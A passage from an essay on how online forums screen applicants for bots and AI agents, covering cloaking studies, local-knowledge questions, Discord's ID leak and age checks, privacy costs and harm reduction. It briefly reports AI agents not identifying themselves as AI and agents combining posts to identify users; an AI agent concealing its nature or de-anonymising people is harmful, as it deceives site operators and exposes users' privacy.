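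Agents that identify themselves honestly already face refusals. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray requested pages from 10,000 popular sites, both as an ordinary browser and under the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for someone. When the requests used ChatGPT's name, 21% of the sites refused them and 5% sent a different page. When the same software identified itself as Firefox, only 0.5% of sites refused. An AI company's real fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages that the researchers' imitation of it had been refused, apparently because sites could verify its internet address.

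The researchers left out login pages, so these figures don't show how many forums would refuse an agent at registration. The figures do suggest that refusing agents by name mostly affects honest users, since a spammer can have the agent identify itself as a browser.

US law is unsettled on whether AI agents have to identify themselves. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a federal appeals court in August threw out a temporary order that a retailer had obtained against a shopping agent. The agent worked inside its users' accounts, and its developer had chosen not to identify it as an AI agent. That ruling doesn't decide the whole case.

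A forum could make a rule about who writes the posts instead of who clicks the buttons. But that rule would make it harder to act on evidence that an agent opened an account, and moderators would have to judge the posts.

The forum would also have to open the exception to anyone who asked, because it couldn't safely limit it to disabled people. An agent's operator could claim to be blind, and asking for proof would mean collecting medical information. W3C notes that disabled people and their organisations usually strongly oppose proposals to let them register for an exemption from CAPTCHAs, because of the effect on privacy and the risk of stigma.

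Disabled people can look like bots even when they write everything themselves. Kingsbury gives the example of an autistic member of woof.group with a special interest in battery technology. Moderators would find it nearly impossible to tell this person from a spambot that posted about both kink and batteries.

### People who belong but don't know the answer

A test of local knowledge can exclude people who belong in the community. A beginner who has just inherited a radio may not yet know what members know. A restorer who speaks little English may know which part fails but not understand the question. People from different countries may also give different correct answers. Asked what glows inside an old radio, an American would probably say "a tube" and a British person "a valve". If the forum's software accepts only "tube", it will reject a British expert who answers "valve".

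The same thing happens with pictures. W3C notes that taxis look different from place to place, so solving a puzzle about them depends partly on where the visitor lives. It treats this as a general problem rather than specifically an accessibility one, so a site can follow its accessibility rule and still confuse foreigners. The local English website had a similar weakness when it asked about something residents would know, because someone who had just moved there might fail.

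Language can exclude people even when a test requires no other knowledge. Most CAPTCHAs with words assume that visitors can read English, and a visitor's keyboard may not have the right letters. Designers can build CAPTCHAs in other languages, and the best of several designs in *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) had a success rate of 90.3%. But a forum with members in 30 countries would need many versions.

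The overall false rejection rate may not reveal who is failing. Here is an invented example for the radio forum:

| Genuine applicants | Number | Share who fail | People refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, fluent in English | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Experienced, little English | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Beginners | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 17% | 17 |

Beginners make up 15% of the applicants and more than half of those refused. The moderators might consider an overall refusal rate of 17% tolerable without realising they are turning away most of the people who came to learn. They might not even know the rate, because people who can't answer may close the page without submitting anything.

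### The identity documents at Discord

Discord is a chat platform where communities run their own groups of channels. Laws in some countries require it to check users' ages. An age check can require the same identity documents as the strictest checks that a user is human, although it doesn't test whether someone is human or belongs to a community.

In October 2025, Discord announced in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that someone had broken into an outside company that handled some of its customer support, and wanted a ransom. The intruder may have taken data from users who had contacted Discord's customer support or safety team, including their names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff, purchase histories and the last four digits of their payment cards. Discord thought the breach might also have exposed photos of about 70,000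 users' government IDs. Passwords and full card numbers were not involved.

The number of documents is disputed. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million ID photos and data from 5.5 million users. The hackers were demanding money, so they had a reason to exaggerate, while Discord had a reason to keep its estimate low. The support company, 5CA, denied handling government IDs for Discord or being hacked, though it said human error might have played a part. 404 Media's *The Discord Hack is Every User's Worst Nightmare* cites a source who said the data was real. The hackers posted some of it in a channel that 404 Media's reporters had joined.

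Discord said it had used the ID photos to review age-related appeals. Some of the people who appealed were presumably adults whom the first check had wrongly judged too young. Letting people correct a false rejection is usually good, but here it created a collection of documents worth stealing.

How much a leak exposes depends partly on how long an organisation keeps its records. If it receives *r* documents a month, deletes each one after *T* months, and an intruder stays for *D* months, the intruder can get about

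*r* × (*T* + *D*)

documents. At 100 a month, an organisation that kept them for five years would expose about 6,000 in a single brief break-in, compared with 100 if it deleted them after a month. But if the intruder stayed for a year, even the careful organisation would expose about 1,300. In September 2026, Techdirt, a technology news blog, reported a case of this kind. Hackers had watched an ID verification company's scans arrive for more than a year, and 153 million scans of driving licences were available.

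A document is therefore safest when the organisation never receives it. In February 2026, Discord announced in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that any company estimating users' ages from their faces would have to do so entirely on the user's device. Discord had tested another supplier in Britain the month before and rejected it because it did not meet this standard. Fortune (2026) reports that information from that test could be stored for up to seven days.

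The system that Discord launched in September estimates a user's age group mostly from information Discord already has, such as how old the account is and what kinds of communities it belongs to. Discord expects more than 90% of users never to have to confirm their age. Adults the system can't classify may be able to use a credit card or an age range from Apple or Google instead of a face scan or ID.

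This reduces the number of documents, but new accounts remain unconfirmed until Discord has enough information, so newcomers are more likely to face a check or lose access to adult content. Discord also accepts that it will put a small percentage of accounts in the wrong group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had criticised an earlier version of the plan in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, arguing that age checks lead to censorship and surveillance.

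### What each check collects

The amount of personal information a check collects has little to do with how well it stops bots. The table compares what an applicant reveals in some of the checks described so far.

| Check | What the applicant gives away | Who may hold it | Can they replace it after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about old radios | An answer that many others also give | The forum, if it keeps the answer | They don't need to |
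| woof.group's application | A statement about their sexuality | Volunteer moderators | No |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Cookies, clicks and details of the browser | Google | Partly |
| Passkey | A public key made for one account | The website | Yes |
| Face or iris scan | Measurements of their body | Their own device, a supplier or an issuer | No |
| Identity card | Name, date of birth, photo and number | The website or a supplier | The number, perhaps |

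The row for reCAPTCHA follows W3C's 2021 description, which lists every cookie Google had set in the previous six months among the data collected. A check that runs in the background saves a disabled visitor from solving a puzzle, but the visitor may not know how much information they gave. Regulators in several countries have issued orders over iris scans.

A written application can reveal sensitive information. A support forum for people with epilepsy might ask when the applicant was diagnosed, and woof.group asks what kinds of kink they enjoy. Moderators also see the applicant's IP address and probably an email address, which may be enough to identify them. Kingsbury worries about members who face repression from the people around them or from the state. For them, a leaked application could do more harm than a leaked identity card, which contains nothing about their sexuality.

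Some simple requirements make people reveal more about themselves than necessary. A reader of Kingsbury's post recalled that spam accounts fell drastically after a forum with more than 100,000 members refused free email addresses such as Gmail. But an address from a university or a personal website often reveals who someone is, and many people have only a free address.

This is a good argument for questions about shared knowledge. Someone who answers a question about radios remains anonymous, needs no particular device, and doesn't have to trust a company in another country. The software can delete the answer after comparing it with the stored one. Someone who is wrongly refused loses a minute and can ask for help.

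The argument holds only if the question is about the subject, not the applicant. Explaining what a capacitor does reveals almost nothing about an applicant, but naming a local shop that sells them reveals roughly where the applicant lives. An AI agent can combine such details with the applicant's later posts to identify the person, as the experiment on Hacker News users showed.

### Reducing the harm

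W3C advises sites to use no more of a check than they need. It suggests starting with a honeypot, a form field that people should leave empty and that simple bots fill in. Hilton's hotel website labelled one "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank" so that screen reader users would know to leave it empty. A labelled honeypot adds almost no work for people, but it probably won't stop an AI agent, which can read the label too.

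If a check is necessary, applicants should have another way to join. Under New Zealand Government guidance, public websites should avoid CAPTCHAs where possible, and any they use should work for more than one sense. A small forum could put a moderator's email address next to its question and let anyone write to that address instead, without giving a reason. A short conversation may be much easier for someone who can't answer the question because of a poor memory or limited English.

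A second route doesn't necessarily let in more bots. If an operator makes one attempt and agents pass the available routes at rates *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the operator will choose the easiest, so the false acceptance rate is

max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …)

Suppose agents pass a forum's question 80% of the time, while people with memory problems pass it 50% of the time. The forum adds a second route, which agents pass 60% of the time and people with memory problems pass 90% of the time. The agents' operator does no better than before, because the original question is still the easier route for agents, but the false rejection rate for people with memory problems falls from 50% to 10%. The operator does gain if the new route is easier for bots, as Google's audio version may have been. A flood of messages to the moderator could also make the email route useless just when people needed it.

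People wrongly refused should be able to appeal, since moderators sometimes mistake real applicants for AI. The refusal page should explain how, because someone without an account can't send a private message. The Discord leak suggests that an appeal shouldn't require more sensitive evidence than the original check. On a radio forum, a moderator could ask about the applicant's interest in radios or admit them on probation.

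A forum that asks for personal statements could delete each one soon after accepting the applicant, because it no longer needs the text. For refused applicants, it could keep the statement until the appeal deadline and then record only the decision. It should also delete the copies in moderators' email notifications and in backups. Deletion makes it harder to notice later that several applications had the same wording, as administrators did with mrfr's name and links. For a server like woof.group, keeping statements for a few weeks may be enough to spot a campaign without building up years of text about members' sex lives.
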